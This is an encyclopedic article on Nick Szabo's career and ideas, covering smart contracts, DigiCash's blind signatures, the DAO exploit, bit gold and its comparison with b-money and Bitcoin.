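# Nick Szabo: smart contracts, bit gold and skepticism about the Singularity

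## Education, work and intellectual circles

Nick Szabo is an American computer scientist and legal scholar. In the 1990s he named and developed the smart contract, a set of promises whose terms software or hardware carries out or enforces. In 1998 he designed bit gold, a form of digital money that anticipated Bitcoin by about a decade. He did this work among people who were discussing superhuman AI long before it drew wide interest, and he later disagreed with many of them about it. He is skeptical of the Singularity, a supposed future point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to predict, and he argues against spending effort on enormous but very improbable catastrophes.

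Szabo keeps a low profile, and much of his writing appeared on his own website and blog. Some dates in his career are known only as ranges. The earliest firm date is 1989, when he earned a computer science degree from the University of Washington in Seattle. The university registrar gave that year to a public radio station in the region, according to KNKX's *Author Says Mysterious Bitcoin Creator May Be A Programmer From Washington State* (2015). A notice from his old department, UW CSE's *New York Times* (2015), also calls him a 1989 alum.

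### Cypherpunks and Extropians

The Cypherpunks were a mailing list and movement, begun in 1992, whose members wanted to use cryptography to protect privacy and free exchange. When the podcaster Tim Ferriss asked Szabo in 2017 where his interest in digital money had started, Szabo began with this group and three of its members, Tim May, Eric Hughes and John Gilmore (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). He said May had a vision of "Galt's Gulch in cyberspace", a reference to the hidden valley in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* where entrepreneurs retreat to do business without interference. May thought strong cryptography could provide the protection that Rand's valley got from imaginary physics.

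Szabo partly agreed, but people in May's free zone would still want to "enforce contracts and protect property", and they would have no courts to do it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but it doesn't make the stranger at the other end deliver the goods. So Szabo and a few others began to ask how computer science might protect business deals as well as secrets. Szabo's reasons were partly political. He told Ferriss that he valued independence from large institutions and that a person in Guatemala should be able to pay a person in Canada without an intermediary in New York.

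The Extropians, who were libertarian technological optimists, had wider interests. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, long-time member Giulio Prisco traces them to the Extropy Institute, which started in California in the 1980s. The institute published a magazine and had a mailing list that covered life extension, freezing the dead in hope of reviving them, nanotechnology, space colonies, AI, copying minds into computers, and cryptography. Hal Finney, who helped develop the encryption program PGP, belonged to both circles, as did Szabo. Prisco remembers Finney, Szabo and Wei Dai, who proposed a digital currency called b-money, as the experts behind much of the list's technical and mathematical detail.

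Szabo's discussions with the Extropians went beyond money. In 1995 he joined the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and five other Extropians in estimating when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. In 2001 he spoke on smart contracts at Extro-5, the Extropy Institute's fifth annual conference. The circle also included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson, who all became prominent in later debates about AI. Szabo had thus spent years among believers in the Singularity by the time he criticized it.

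How his views developed in those years is less clear, because Prisco writes as an admirer and the list's archives were at first half secret. Finney later regretted that much of the early discussion had disappeared.

### One-way functions and signatures

The cryptography that interested both circles depends on one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but finding the primes from their product may take far longer than anyone can wait. A hash function is a one-way function that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text changes the string completely. Since nobody has a practical way to work back from a string to a text that produces it, the string can serve as a fingerprint of the text. Undoing a one-way function is still not strictly impossible. The investor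 Naval Ravikant, who co-hosted the interview with Ferriss, said "impossible" at one point and then corrected himself to "improbable".

A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a document, the signer computes its hash and applies the private key to the hash. Anyone can then apply the public key to the signature and check whether the result matches the document's hash. If it does, the holder of the private key signed exactly that document, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

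In the signature system called RSA the arithmetic is short. The public key consists of a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. The private key is another exponent, *d*. The signer chooses *d* so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time, gives back the original number. For a hash *h*, the signature is

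*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The check is whether *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*.

### DigiCash and the problem of double spending

The cryptographer David Chaum founded DigiCash in 1989 to turn this mathematics into electronic cash. A bank could already have issued digital notes by signing serial numbers, but it would have recognized the numbers when shops returned the notes and known what each customer bought. Chaum's solution was the blind signature, which lets a bank sign a note without seeing it. He compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the note inside.

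The procedure works even with small numbers. Suppose the bank's public key is *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and its private key is *d* = 7.

1. The customer's software picks a random serial number and computes its hash. Suppose the hash is 5.
2. It picks a random blinding factor *r*, say 2, and multiplies the hash by *r*^*e*. That is 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33. The software sends the 7 to the bank.
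3. The bank takes the value of the coin from the customer's account and signs the 7. Its result is 7^7 mod 33 = 28.
4. The software divides by the blinding factor, and 28 ÷ 2 = 14.

The 14 is a valid signature on the 5, since 14^3 = 2,744 and 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, but the bank has seen only the 7 and the 28. The blinding factor drops out because (*h* × *r*^*e*)^*d* equals *h*^*d* × *r* when only remainders count. Real keys have hundreds of digits and require a form of division that works with remainders, but the steps are the same. The hash stops a forger from picking any number as a signature, cubing it, and declaring the result to be a serial number. The forger would instead need a serial number whose hash equals that result, and so would have to run the hash function backward.

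Blinding hides who spent a coin but doesn't prevent copying. The coin is a string of digits, and a copy carries the same valid signature as the original. A shop can't tell from the coin whether the customer has already spent it elsewhere, so it sends the coin to the bank before handing over the goods. The bank checks the signature, looks for the serial number on a list of spent coins, and pays only if the number is new. In 1988 Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor published a version that didn't need this instant check. Each coin contained the customer's identity in a hidden form that was revealed only if the same coin was spent twice. This catches a cheat only afterwards, and somebody still has to compare the deposits.

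The bank therefore remained a trusted third party, an outsider whose honesty and competence the transaction depends on. Although customers no longer had to trust it with their privacy, they still relied on it to handle the money and decide how much to issue.

Szabo told Ferriss that he had worked for DigiCash, which made what amounted to a banknote that relied on trust in a central issuer, and that he became dissatisfied with it. In an earlier era, the holder of a private bank's note could exchange it for gold. Szabo wanted something in cyberspace to serve the purpose that gold had served, and this led to bit gold.

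According to later accounts, Szabo worked in DigiCash's Amsterdam office during the 1990s. There is no reliable record of his title, duties or dates of employment, though the dates must fall between the company's founding in 1989 and its bankruptcy in 1998. DigiCash began a public trial in 1994 and had some 5,000 users and 300 merchants by 1998. There are no grounds for crediting Szabo with the blind signature, which Chaum had described in 1982, before the company existed.

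### The essays and the law degree

Szabo wrote in 2005 that he had spent several years as an information security engineer, without naming employers. His personal website holds technical papers on smart contracts, randomness and secure protocols, along with essays on Sumerian clay seals, old Irish law and shell money. In one essay he asks why medieval Europe developed the mechanical clock and the hourglass at the same time, and why employers came to pay for hours instead of output. Many of these pieces are about how people who have little reason to trust one another can secure a deal.

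One argument from the site, which Szabo presented at a Berlin workshop in May 1999, has held up well. Many technologists then expected readers to pay a few cents or less for each web page. Szabo answered that computers had made payments cheaper to process but had not reduced the effort of deciding whether a page was worth the price. Below a certain price, that effort is a greater burden to the buyer than the payment itself.

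Szabo earned his law degree, a Juris Doctor, after much of this work. It is from George Washington University in Washington, D.C., which is easily confused with the University of Washington on the other side of the country. Bitcoin News mistakenly names George Mason University. The best evidence is Szabo's own paper, *Origins of the Non-Delegation Doctrine*, which lists The George Washington University Law School under his name.

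In the same paper he cites a book that Princeton University Press published in 2004, so he cannot have finished the paper before then. In October 2005 he described Orin Kerr, a George Washington professor, as teaching at "my law school". Both clues suggest that he studied law in the mid-2000s, but they do not establish when he enrolled or graduated.

Szabo was a programmer with an interest in contract law when he published his main papers on smart contracts, between 1994 and 1997. When Ferriss asked about his two degrees, Szabo said that he had studied law largely because of smart contracts, as a "reality check" on ideas he had developed as a computer scientist. Earlier in the conversation he had named law school as one source of his interest in contracts, which makes the order less clear, but when Ferriss asked directly, he confirmed that smart contracts came first.

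In law school he also picked up a habit he calls quantum thought. Law students have to argue the plaintiff's case and then the defendant's in exams, each as if it were true, even though the conclusions contradict each other. Szabo compares this to Schrödinger's cat, which is both alive and dead until someone opens the box.

Szabo draws on both of his trainings in the non-delegation paper, which is about how far Congress may hand its power to make law to the executive. He applies the principle of least authority, a rule in computer security that a program or user should have only the access needed for the job, and finds the same idea in an anonymous Maryland writer of 1776. He also objects to the usual picture of a "balance" of powers, because it presents a sequence of steps as forces that all act at once. He instead sets out a procedure much like one a security engineer would design to prevent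 fraud. The government may take a person's life, liberty or property only after both houses of the legislature have passed a general law, the executive has applied it, and a court has made a final decision in the case. Each branch has a veto because no branch can do another's work, so an unjust result requires at least two of them to collude.

### Unenumerated and later work

Szabo started the blog Unenumerated in October 2005 and explained the name in one of its first posts. The name refers both to the Ninth Amendment to the United States Constitution, under which the people keep rights that the document does not list, and to the blog's topics, which he thought too varied to list. He gave Ferriss much the same explanation twelve years later, adding that new technology calls for rights that nobody could have written down in advance.

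Within three months he had posted about software patents, surveillance, the law on unauthorized access to computers, large structures in space and ancient Chinese auditing. His posts on AI came later and are a small share of the total. Some of the historical posts are openly speculative. In December 2005, for instance, he proposed that the need to defend farmland had shaped property law, and labeled the steps of his argument as hypotheses. Others grew out of longer research, such as his paper on medieval English courts whose owners held jurisdiction as a kind of property.

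His next known job was at Vaurum, a Bitcoin company in Palo Alto, California, later renamed Mirror. The *New York Times* reporter Nathaniel Popper told KNKX that Szabo joined in 2014 and helped turn the company toward digital financial contracts. The company kept his role secret, and Popper said Szabo left the same year out of concern for his privacy.

By the time of the 2017 interview, the Universidad Francisco Marroquín in Guatemala had given Szabo an honorary doctorate in social sciences and an honorary professorship. Ravikant said the university had cited an essay in which Szabo argues that wasting a lot of computing power can be worthwhile if it lets strangers deal with each other without a trusted intermediary. Szabo had just lectured there on the origins of money and on cryptocurrency. Asked why he writes so much, he told Ferriss that he would rather sit at home with his own thoughts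 than think what a boss wanted him to think.

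## Smart contracts: building agreements into machines

Szabo refined his definition of a smart contract over several years. He first defined it in *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1994) as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages between parties or their computers. He wanted these protocols to handle ordinary contract terms, such as payment dates, confidentiality and liens (a lender's claims on property that secures a debt). He also wanted them to reduce fraud, accidents and the need for trusted intermediaries. If they worked, businesses would lose less to fraud and spend less on arbitration and enforcement.

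Szabo regarded the card terminals in shops as crude smart contracts and digital cash as a good example. But digital cash only moves money. A complete sale also needs a protocol which guarantees that neither payment nor delivery happens without the other. Merchants in 1994 relied on certified mail, credit histories and collection agencies for that.

A year later, in *Smart Contracts Glossary*, Szabo (1995) redefined the smart contract as a set of promises, including the protocols by which the parties carry them out. He called the contracts smart only by comparison with paper ones, and wrote that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied". In *Smart Contracts*, a partial rewrite of an article from the Extropians' magazine, Szabo (1996) now required the promises to be in digital form, listed four aims of contract design, and proposed building contracts into hardware and software so that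 breaking them would be expensive. *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (Szabo, 1997) added user interfaces and lessons from accounting, and covered the whole life of a deal, from the search for a partner to the settlement of disputes.

A paper contract relies on people to keep their promises and on courts if they don't, while a smart contract includes machinery that carries out some of its terms. A smart contract may not be legally a contract. *Emerging Technology's Language Wars*, an article in the Wisconsin Law Review, quotes Szabo's reply to lawyers who asked whether courts would enforce smart contracts. He said they were not meant to be legally binding, but served "by other means" some of the functions of traditional contracts, such as controlling assets and giving people a reason to do what they agreed to.

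Szabo told Ferriss that smart contracts can do two basic things: verify one party's performance and automate another's. An automatic payment, such as a standing order for rent, does only the second, so it pays the landlord on the first of the month even if the roof has fallen in. The distinction isn't sharp, since Szabo also counted digital cash as a smart contract.

Many programmers now use "smart contract" for any program on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers copy and extend under common rules. Szabo accepts this as a second definition, but it overlaps only partly with his own. A vending machine fits his original idea but doesn't use a blockchain. A blockchain program that only stores a list doesn't fit it, because the program contains no promises between parties.

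### The four design aims

The first aim is observability: the parties can see whether each is keeping the agreement. Szabo's example of a failure is the grocery checkout, where the terminal may be linking customers' names to their purchases in a database and neither the customer nor the clerk can tell. He calls such hidden actions "smart fine print". In 1997 he illustrated them with a tiny program that checks whether *x* is true and, if so, displays "x is false".

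Verifiability means that a party can prove to an adjudicator, such as a judge or arbitrator, that someone has kept or broken the contract. Szabo gives an example from shops that predates computers. A price of 99 cents forces the clerk to open the cash register to make change, and the register then produces a receipt. If money later goes missing, the owner can compare the cash with the record.

In law, privity is the rule that outsiders have no say in enforcing a contract. Szabo extended it to cover what outsiders may know. Suppose Alice wants to buy something from Bob, and neither wants to name a price first. In a later revision of the 1997 paper, Szabo describes a cryptographic method that lets their computers jointly find out whether her bid exceeds his asking price. Neither learns the other's figure directly, and no broker learns either figure. The method was very slow because every step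 of the calculation required a message over the network.

This aim often conflicts with observability and verifiability, because evidence is no use unless somebody sees it. A common compromise is to reveal confidential details only if a dispute arises.

The 1996 article adds enforceability, while aiming to need as little enforcement as possible. In Szabo's example, Alice will pay Bob, a New York taxi driver, $100 to get her to her destination on time, but she doesn't trust him enough to pay first, and he doesn't trust her to pay afterwards. So she tears a $100 bill in two and gives him half. She has already given up the money and gains nothing by keeping her half, while Bob can only get his $100 by finishing the trip. The cryptographer Markus Jakobsson designed a digital version, but it still needs a trusted third party to judge whether the ride took place.

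Szabo was less settled about enforceability than about the other three objectives. The 1995 glossary has no entry for it, and in 1997 he listed only three objectives and discussed enforcement separately.

### Preventing a breach and punishing it

Szabo calls a combination lock on a room full of trade secrets proactive security because it makes theft difficult, and a camera in the same room reactive security because it helps the owner win in court after a theft. Contract law is mostly reactive. It lets people break their promises and then makes them pay, and the prospect of paying leads most people to keep their promises.

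Szabo thought legal enforcement would work badly online. Police can't arrest someone over a network, and the two sides of a deal may live under different courts, so a judgment may be of little use even to the winner. The 1997 paper therefore concentrates on protection that doesn't depend on the police. Ideally, a breach is impossible, or either party can leave with little loss if the other defaults.

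Prevention doesn't have to be perfect. A rational thief will leave a mechanism alone as long as breaking it costs more than he would gain. Szabo also wanted contracts to withstand careless vandals, who don't make this calculation. He set aside attackers who would spend heavily just to cause damage, such as armies, because ordinary businesses seldom face them.

### The vending machine and the car

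The vending machine is Szabo's "primitive ancestor" of the smart contract. In the interview with Ferriss he went through a purchase from an old mechanical one:

1. The customer puts in a quarter and selects a soda that costs a dime.
2. The coin mechanism recognizes the quarter, which verifies the customer's performance.
3. The machine's logic determines that the customer is owed 15 cents.
4. The machine releases the soda with a dime and a nickel, which carries out the seller's side.

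Anyone with coins can make this contract, and the seller doesn't need to know who the customer is. A locked box protects the coins well enough as long as breaking into it costs more than they are worth. But the machine handles only the part of the sale that its maker foresaw, so a customer whose can gets stuck still has to call the company.

The car is a harder case because the buyer drives it away before paying for it. Szabo described credit as one of the basic unsolved problems of smart contracts. Credit reports, collateral and the seizure of wages all bring in third parties. His proposal was to let the buyer and the bank share control of the car itself. The idea is already in the 1994 paper, and Szabo built it up in stages in 1997:

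1. The car starts only if the owner's key passes a challenge-response test. The car sends a challenge, and only a device that holds the right secret can answer it. This stops thieves, but it also stops the "repo man" who repossesses cars for the bank.
2. The designer therefore adds a back door that lets the bank in. Now the bank could take the car from a customer who has paid on time.
3. The software opens the back door only when payments have been overdue for a certain period.
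4. The final payment closes the back door permanently.

With a lease, the last step would instead end the driver's access. Each stage makes the lock match the terms of the agreement between buyer and bank more closely.

Szabo saw that the rule in step 3 was still too simple. It would be "rude", he wrote, to disable the car "while it's doing 75 down the freeway", and he called for exceptions for hardship and for safe operation. The freeway problem is fairly easy to fix. A designer could write

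*the bank's key works if payment is over 30 days late and the car is parked*,

and a sensor could check the second condition. But the car might be parked on a mountain road in winter, or outside the house of someone about to go into labor. Hardship is more difficult still. The software can detect that no payment has arrived, but it can't tell whether the buyer is cheating, has lost a job, or paid a bank that misplaced the money. The designer must either foresee all such cases or give some person the power to overrule the lock, and that person is a trusted third party again.

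### Incomplete contracts

Critics of smart contracts generalize from cases like this one. No one can write down everything that might happen during a contract, so people leave gaps and rely on courts, custom and goodwill to fill them. In *Smart contract platforms != Law*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2014) accepted that code could play a part in the law but saw no way that it would replace law entirely. Some enthusiasts hoped for more. Cohney and Hoffman (2020) quote Primavera De Filippi and Samer Hassan, who wrote that smart contracts "are actually meant to replace legal contracts".

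Szabo had conceded the premise well before this debate. In 1997 he wrote that most contract disputes involve an event that the parties did not foresee or specify, and that protocols, "unlike most real-world contracts", must be unambiguous and complete. He claimed that software could secure relationships that people can fully specify as algorithms. He didn't propose to discard contract law, which the 1996 article compares to the result of a very long computation that people starting from scratch might need centuries to repeat. How much of commerce people could specify so completely remained an open question, and for years there was little chance to find out. *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law* (Byrne, 2023) describes smart contracts as "obscure curiosities for nearly two decades".

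### Ethereum and the DAO

Ethereum, a blockchain that started in 2015, brought smart contracts out of obscurity. Its founder, Vitalik Buterin, took the term from Szabo and wrote in Ethereum's founding paper that Bitcoin offered only a weak version of the idea. Bitcoin can enforce a few simple conditions, such as requiring several people to sign a payment. Programs on Ethereum are written in a general-purpose language and can hold and pay out its currency, ether. Thousands of computers run each program and compare results, so no single operator can quietly change the outcome. According to *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, combining contract software with blockchains made it possible for a decentralized network to enforce contracts.

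Szabo was enthusiastic about Ethereum but told Ferriss that its flexibility gave attackers more ways in, as extra doors and windows do in a house. A major attack of this kind had already happened by then.

The DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund that ran as a set of programs on Ethereum. O'Hara describes the general idea, with some irony, as replacing a hierarchy of irrational humans and their untidy law with a network of equals bound by smart contracts. Investors bought tokens with ether and were to vote on which projects the fund would support. The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens between April 30 and May 28, 2016, for some 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. By late May, people were already worried about weaknesses in the code.

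On June 17 an attacker began to drain the fund by exploiting a flaw in how the program handled withdrawals. It sent a member's ether first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. With a balance of 10, for example, the attacker's own program would receive 10 ether and immediately request another withdrawal, before The DAO's program had reduced the balance. Because the balance still showed 10, The DAO's program would pay again, and the attacker could repeat the request many times. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total and worth roughly $50 million.

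A delay in the code also kept the attacker from moving the money out for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to argue. Most of them adopted a "hard fork", a change to the blockchain's rules. It transferred the ether to a recovery address, and token holders who accepted the fork could exchange their tokens for ether without loss, as LexBlog reports. A minority refused on principle to rewrite the outcome and continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

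This episode supports the critics. The program had done what its code specified, and the code had no exception for this event. To call the event a theft, people had to ask what the investors had meant to agree to, which is the kind of question a judge asks. They then overruled the contract by collective decision, with no settled procedure for doing so. The rescue depended on the size of the loss and on the lucky delay, so someone who loses a few hundred dollars to a similar bug can't expect a whole blockchain to change its rules.

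The DAO is weaker evidence against Szabo's own version of the idea. It failed the test he had set for the vending machine, since it kept $150 million behind a new mechanism that cost little to break. The immediate cause was also a programming error, which a more careful programmer could have avoided by reversing the two steps. More careful programming would not have helped in a hardship case like the car buyer's, where the difficulty lies in the agreement itself.

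### Wet code and dry code

Szabo handles the problem of judgment by dividing the work between people and machines. In *Wet Code and Dry*, he calls anything that brains interpret "wet code" and anything that computers interpret "dry code". Law and traditional contracts are wet. Smart contracts are "mostly dry" but have "surprisingly soggy portions", such as the menus and messages through which people tell the software what they want. Internet domain names are a similar mixture, because computers look up the addresses automatically while trademark law governs who may use a name.

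Wet and dry code can look alike because both follow a grammar. But Szabo argues that programmers can't make a computer understand most human language as a brain does, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the language means. Terms like "reasonable care" therefore stay wet, while an interest payment can be written as dry code.

The essay was circulating by April 2014, when Byrne (2014) quoted it in *Wet Code* and complained that Szabo came close to treating dry code as the better kind. That view is hard to find in the essay, where Szabo writes that each kind has strengths and weaknesses and that the two must interact to solve real problems. His practical suggestions fit this position. In *A Formal Language for Analyzing Contracts*, Szabo (2002) had already drafted a small language for contract terms that both professionals and computers could read. He told Ferriss that when no computer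 can check a condition, the parties can require an arbitrator's signature before the software releases the money.

He also looks for ways to make wet terms drier. Flood insurance normally needs an adjuster to estimate the damage. A hotel could instead insure its income, with software that pays out when its recorded revenue falls below an agreed level. This removes the need for an adjuster, but it gives the hotel a reason to falsify its accounts, so somebody may have to audit them.

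### Current use and legal treatment

Szabo expected finance to come first, because options, futures and secured loans follow clear logical rules. In 2017 he imagined grandmothers in India and teenagers in Indiana trading such contracts through an "online vending machine in the cloud" within ten to twenty years. Finance is where smart contracts have caught on. People use them to trade tokens and to borrow against digital collateral, which the software can sell if its value falls too far. These loans are easier to automate than car loans because the collateral stays on the blockchain.

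Smart contracts are still subject to the law. In July 2017 the SEC (2017), the US securities regulator, used its investigation of The DAO to warn that federal securities law also applies to "virtual" organizations. Several US states, including Arizona and Tennessee, have passed statutes on smart contracts. In England and Wales, the Law Commission concluded in 2021 that existing law could already recognize and enforce agreements with some terms written in code.

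In November 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled on Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where coins came from. It held that the service's unchangeable smart contracts were not property that the Treasury could block, since no one could own or control them. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on the service in March 2025. European lawmakers tried to prevent unstoppable code by requiring, in the EU's Data Act, that smart contracts carrying out data-sharing agreements have a way to stop or interrupt them, much as Szabo had wanted for the car on the freeway. The requirement took effect in September 2025, and two months later the European Commission proposed deleting it.

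## Bit gold and its relation to Bitcoin

In *Bit Gold*, Szabo objected that the value of modern money depends on trust in a third party, which he blamed for the inflations and hyperinflations of the 20th century. Private banknotes had the same weakness. Gold largely avoided it because nobody can produce much gold cheaply. But testing the metal at every sale costs too much, so people came to rely on an official stamp on coins, which again meant trusting a third party. Gold is also risky to move, as the British found when they shipped it to Canada past German submarines in the First World War, and nobody can send it over the internet.

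Szabo proposed bit gold as a string of bits with gold's main advantage. He had the idea in 1998, on a private mailing list where Wei Dai was working out b-money at the same time, and Szabo published most of it on his blog in December 2005. The Bitcoin Annotated's *Bit Gold* gives the day as December 29. The blog page later carried the date December 27, 2008, as in Unenumerated's *Bit gold* (2008). The earlier date is right, because the post's web address still contains "2005/12" and Bitcoin Wiki's *Talk:Bit Gold proposal* (2011) links to a copy that the Internet Archive saved in March 2006.

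### Unforgeable costliness

Szabo wanted to copy the advantage of unforgeable costliness. An object has it if making the object takes substantial resources and nobody can fake having spent them. Scarcity alone is weaker. A bank that signs only a thousand digital coins makes them scarce, but it can sign another thousand tomorrow with almost no effort, so the coins stay scarce only as long as the bank restrains itself. The use of resources must also be easy to check. A novelist may spend ten years on a manuscript, but readers can't confirm that from the pages.

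Szabo had engineering as well as political reasons for not relying on a bank's restraint. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), he argued that a designer who assumes a trusted third party has left the hardest part of the problem to somebody else. He had helped build one such party, a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites and other users of encryption. Verisign, the most popular certificate authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost users a few dollars. Szabo liked a proposal by other researchers to replace the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", which makes the weakness obvious.

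He conceded that no protocol is free of such weaknesses. Bit gold follows his advice for dealing with them. The designer should find each third party, estimate what it will cost, and remove it if possible. Otherwise the designer should divide its job among several parties, so that the system still works if a few of them cheat.

### From puzzle to property

The valuable object in bit gold is the answer to a puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to find a number that, when added to a given text, produces a hash beginning with ten binary zeros. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error. Each attempt has a 1 in 2^10 chance of success, so a computer needs about 1,000 attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles that number. Once the answer is found, anyone can check it with a single calculation.

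Such an answer is a proof of work. The computer scientists Narayanan and Clark (2017), in *Bitcoin's Academic Pedigree*, trace the idea to 1992, when Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that email senders attach one to each message, which would make spam expensive. Adam Back, a Cypherpunk, independently invented a simpler version called hashcash in 1997. Back presented hashcash as a form of cash, but one person could not pass a token on to another. Bit gold adds a way to own the answers and transfer them:

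1. Everyone starts from the same public string of bits, the challenge.
2. Alice's computer searches for a string that solves the puzzle for that challenge.
3. Several independent timestamp services record when the solution appeared.
4. Alice enters the challenge and the timestamped solution in a property title registry, which a group of servers maintains.
5. Her solution supplies the challenge for the next string.

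Step 5 prevents anyone from stockpiling solutions, because the next puzzle doesn't exist until someone has solved the last one. If Alice offers her string to Bob, he looks in the registry to see whether she owns it, then checks the challenge, solution and timestamp to judge its value. The string is public, and Alice doesn't need to hide it because she owns it as long as the latest registry entry names her key.

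### Preventing double spending

DigiCash needed a bank to keep the list of spent coins. In *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority*, Szabo (1998) designed a substitute for the bank that could also record who owns land, shares or internet names. Each title names a piece of property and its owner's public key. To sell, Alice signs a message that assigns the title to Bob's public key. Bob can later transfer it to Carol in the same way, so each title carries a chain of signatures. The servers that record the titles can't forge a transfer even if they all conspire, because none of them has Alice's private key. But Alice can still cheat by signing the same title over to both Bob and Carol.

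The servers detect this by voting, under a scheme Szabo borrowed from Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter's work on databases in which some servers are dishonest. Suppose there are five servers, of which at most one is dishonest, and every transfer must reach four of them. Any two groups of four share at least three servers, at least two of which are honest. If Alice gives the title to Bob through one group and then tries to give it to Carol through another, at least two honest servers in the second group already have Bob on record and outvote the dishonest one. In general, to withstand *f* dishonest servers, any two groups must share at least 2*f* + 1 members, which requires more than 4*f* servers in total.

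Szabo's summary of the procedure is looser than the theorem. In his version, Alice notifies only 2*f* + 1 servers, which would be three of the five, and Bob consults the same number. Their two groups may have just one server in common, and that server could be the dishonest one.

Voting also lets a quarter of the servers block a transfer by refusing to process it. As a remedy, Szabo proposed that the honest servers leave, take the old titles with them and start a new registry. The rules and signatures are public, so users can see which group kept to the rules. Szabo considered this public audit trail more important to security than the vote.

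### Pricing strings of different ages

Unlike ounces of pure gold, bit gold strings differ in value because computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a puzzle takes about a trillion attempts to solve, which cost $8 in 2000, and the cost halves every year. By 2003, solving the same puzzle costs $1. If shops treated strings from the two years as equal, people would make new ones for $1 and spend them as if they were worth $8.

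The timestamps prevent this. Traders can see how many strings appeared in each period and will pay less for those from plentiful periods. If prices settle at $8 for a string from 2000 and $1 for one from 2003, a dealer can put together units worth $40 in several ways:

- five strings from 2000 (5 × $8)
- three from 2000 and sixteen from 2003 (3 × $8 + 16 × $1)
- forty from 2003 (40 × $1)

Customers can then spend the units without caring what is in them, and anyone can check a dealer's arithmetic against the market prices.

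In *Bit Gold Markets*, Szabo compared this to sorting rare postage stamps into pools of equal value, and argued that it would work better for bit gold. Lost stamps may turn up, and collectors' tastes change. The number of strings from a past week is public and can't grow, and no string is prettier than another, so relative prices should hold steady. His argument is more convincing about supply than demand. If one week produced eight times as many strings as another, a buyer still wouldn't know how much less each string from that week should be worth. Collectors might also pay extra for strings from the first week.

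Daniel Nagy raised a similar doubt in a comment under *Bit gold* (2008), asking for the exchange rate between a billion computing cycles today and a billion next year. He also wondered why anyone would want proof of wasted effort. In 2011 he added that a currency whose pieces had floating prices would be useless for keeping accounts. Szabo replied that the unit could be the value of a fixed number of bits from the first week, and that competing banks could issue notes redeemable in any strings of that value. Customers would be relying on banks again, but the banks would be easier to trust because anyone could inspect their reserves in the registry.

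Szabo himself identified another flaw, which he left to the market to resolve. Someone who secretly built a far more efficient machine could flood the market before traders noticed, because a timestamp shows when a string appeared but not how much it cost to make.

### Comparison with b-money and Bitcoin

Dai's *b-money* also proposed creating money from computing, but recorded it as account balances. Anyone who solved a new puzzle would receive units equal to the cost of solving it, measured in a standard basket of goods. If the puzzle took 100 hours on the most economical computer, and 100 hours of computing cost three baskets, the solver would get three units. In Dai's first version, every participant keeps a copy of all the accounts, which requires a broadcast channel that nobody can jam. Dai called this version impractical. In the second version, a smaller group of servers keeps the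 accounts and puts down deposits that they can lose for misconduct.

Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin in January 2009. Computers called miners gather transactions into a block and race to solve a puzzle tied to that block. The winner adds the block to the chain and receives new bitcoins. The puzzle solution determines who may add to the record, but it is not itself money. Other miners will normally build on the block only if it is valid, so a miner who cheats loses the reward. The reward began at 50 bitcoins and halves about every four years.

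| | Bit gold | b-money | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees on the record | Registry servers, by vote | All participants, or a group of servers | Miners, in proportion to computing power |
| What happens when computing gets cheaper | Traders pay less for newer strings | Account keepers agree on a new cost, or hold an auction | The software makes the puzzles harder |
| Whether units are interchangeable | Only after dealers bundle them | Yes | Yes |

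Dai worried that account keepers would struggle to agree on computing costs, because technology advances quickly and sometimes in secret. He proposed instead that they decide how much money to create and let people bid to create it by solving puzzles. Nakamoto removed the need to judge cost. If the miners' total computing power doubles, blocks that should take ten minutes arrive every five, and the software then doubles the difficulty of the puzzles. A miner with a secret, faster machine gets a larger share of the new coins but can't speed up their creation for long.

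Szabo wasn't sure whether this was "more feature or more bug". It is simpler than his market in strings, but Bitcoin's supply can't respond to demand. Higher prices lead people to mine more gold, and would have led them to make more bit gold. In Szabo's view, Bitcoin is therefore much more exposed than gold to severe deflation, in which money gains value so fast that lending stops and debtors go bankrupt.

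### Participants who can be faked

The main security problem in bit gold is that the registry counts servers. The voting scheme works as long as fewer than a quarter of all servers are dishonest. If 100 servers are honest, an attacker can break this guarantee by adding 34 dishonest ones, for a total of 134. On an open network, one computer can pose as all 34. With a few hundred more false identities, the attacker could show Bob one record and Carol another. This is a Sybil attack, which John Douceur analyzed formally in 2002, four years after Szabo designed the registry.

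Narayanan and Clark conclude that bit gold and b-money were not very secure unless a gatekeeper or proof of work controlled who could join. A gatekeeper would be the kind of third party that Szabo wanted to avoid. Szabo's registry had a consensus algorithm to prevent double spending, so Narayanan and Clark go too far in writing that neither proposal included one. But the algorithm assumed that somebody could count the participants honestly.

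Bitcoin gives influence to computing power instead of identities, so a miner who invents a thousand names for one machine is no more likely to win the next block. But anyone with more than half of the mining power can still rewrite the record and spend coins twice. In *Bitcoin, what took ye so long?*, Szabo acknowledged that Nakamoto had fixed "a significant security shortcoming" in the design of bit gold.

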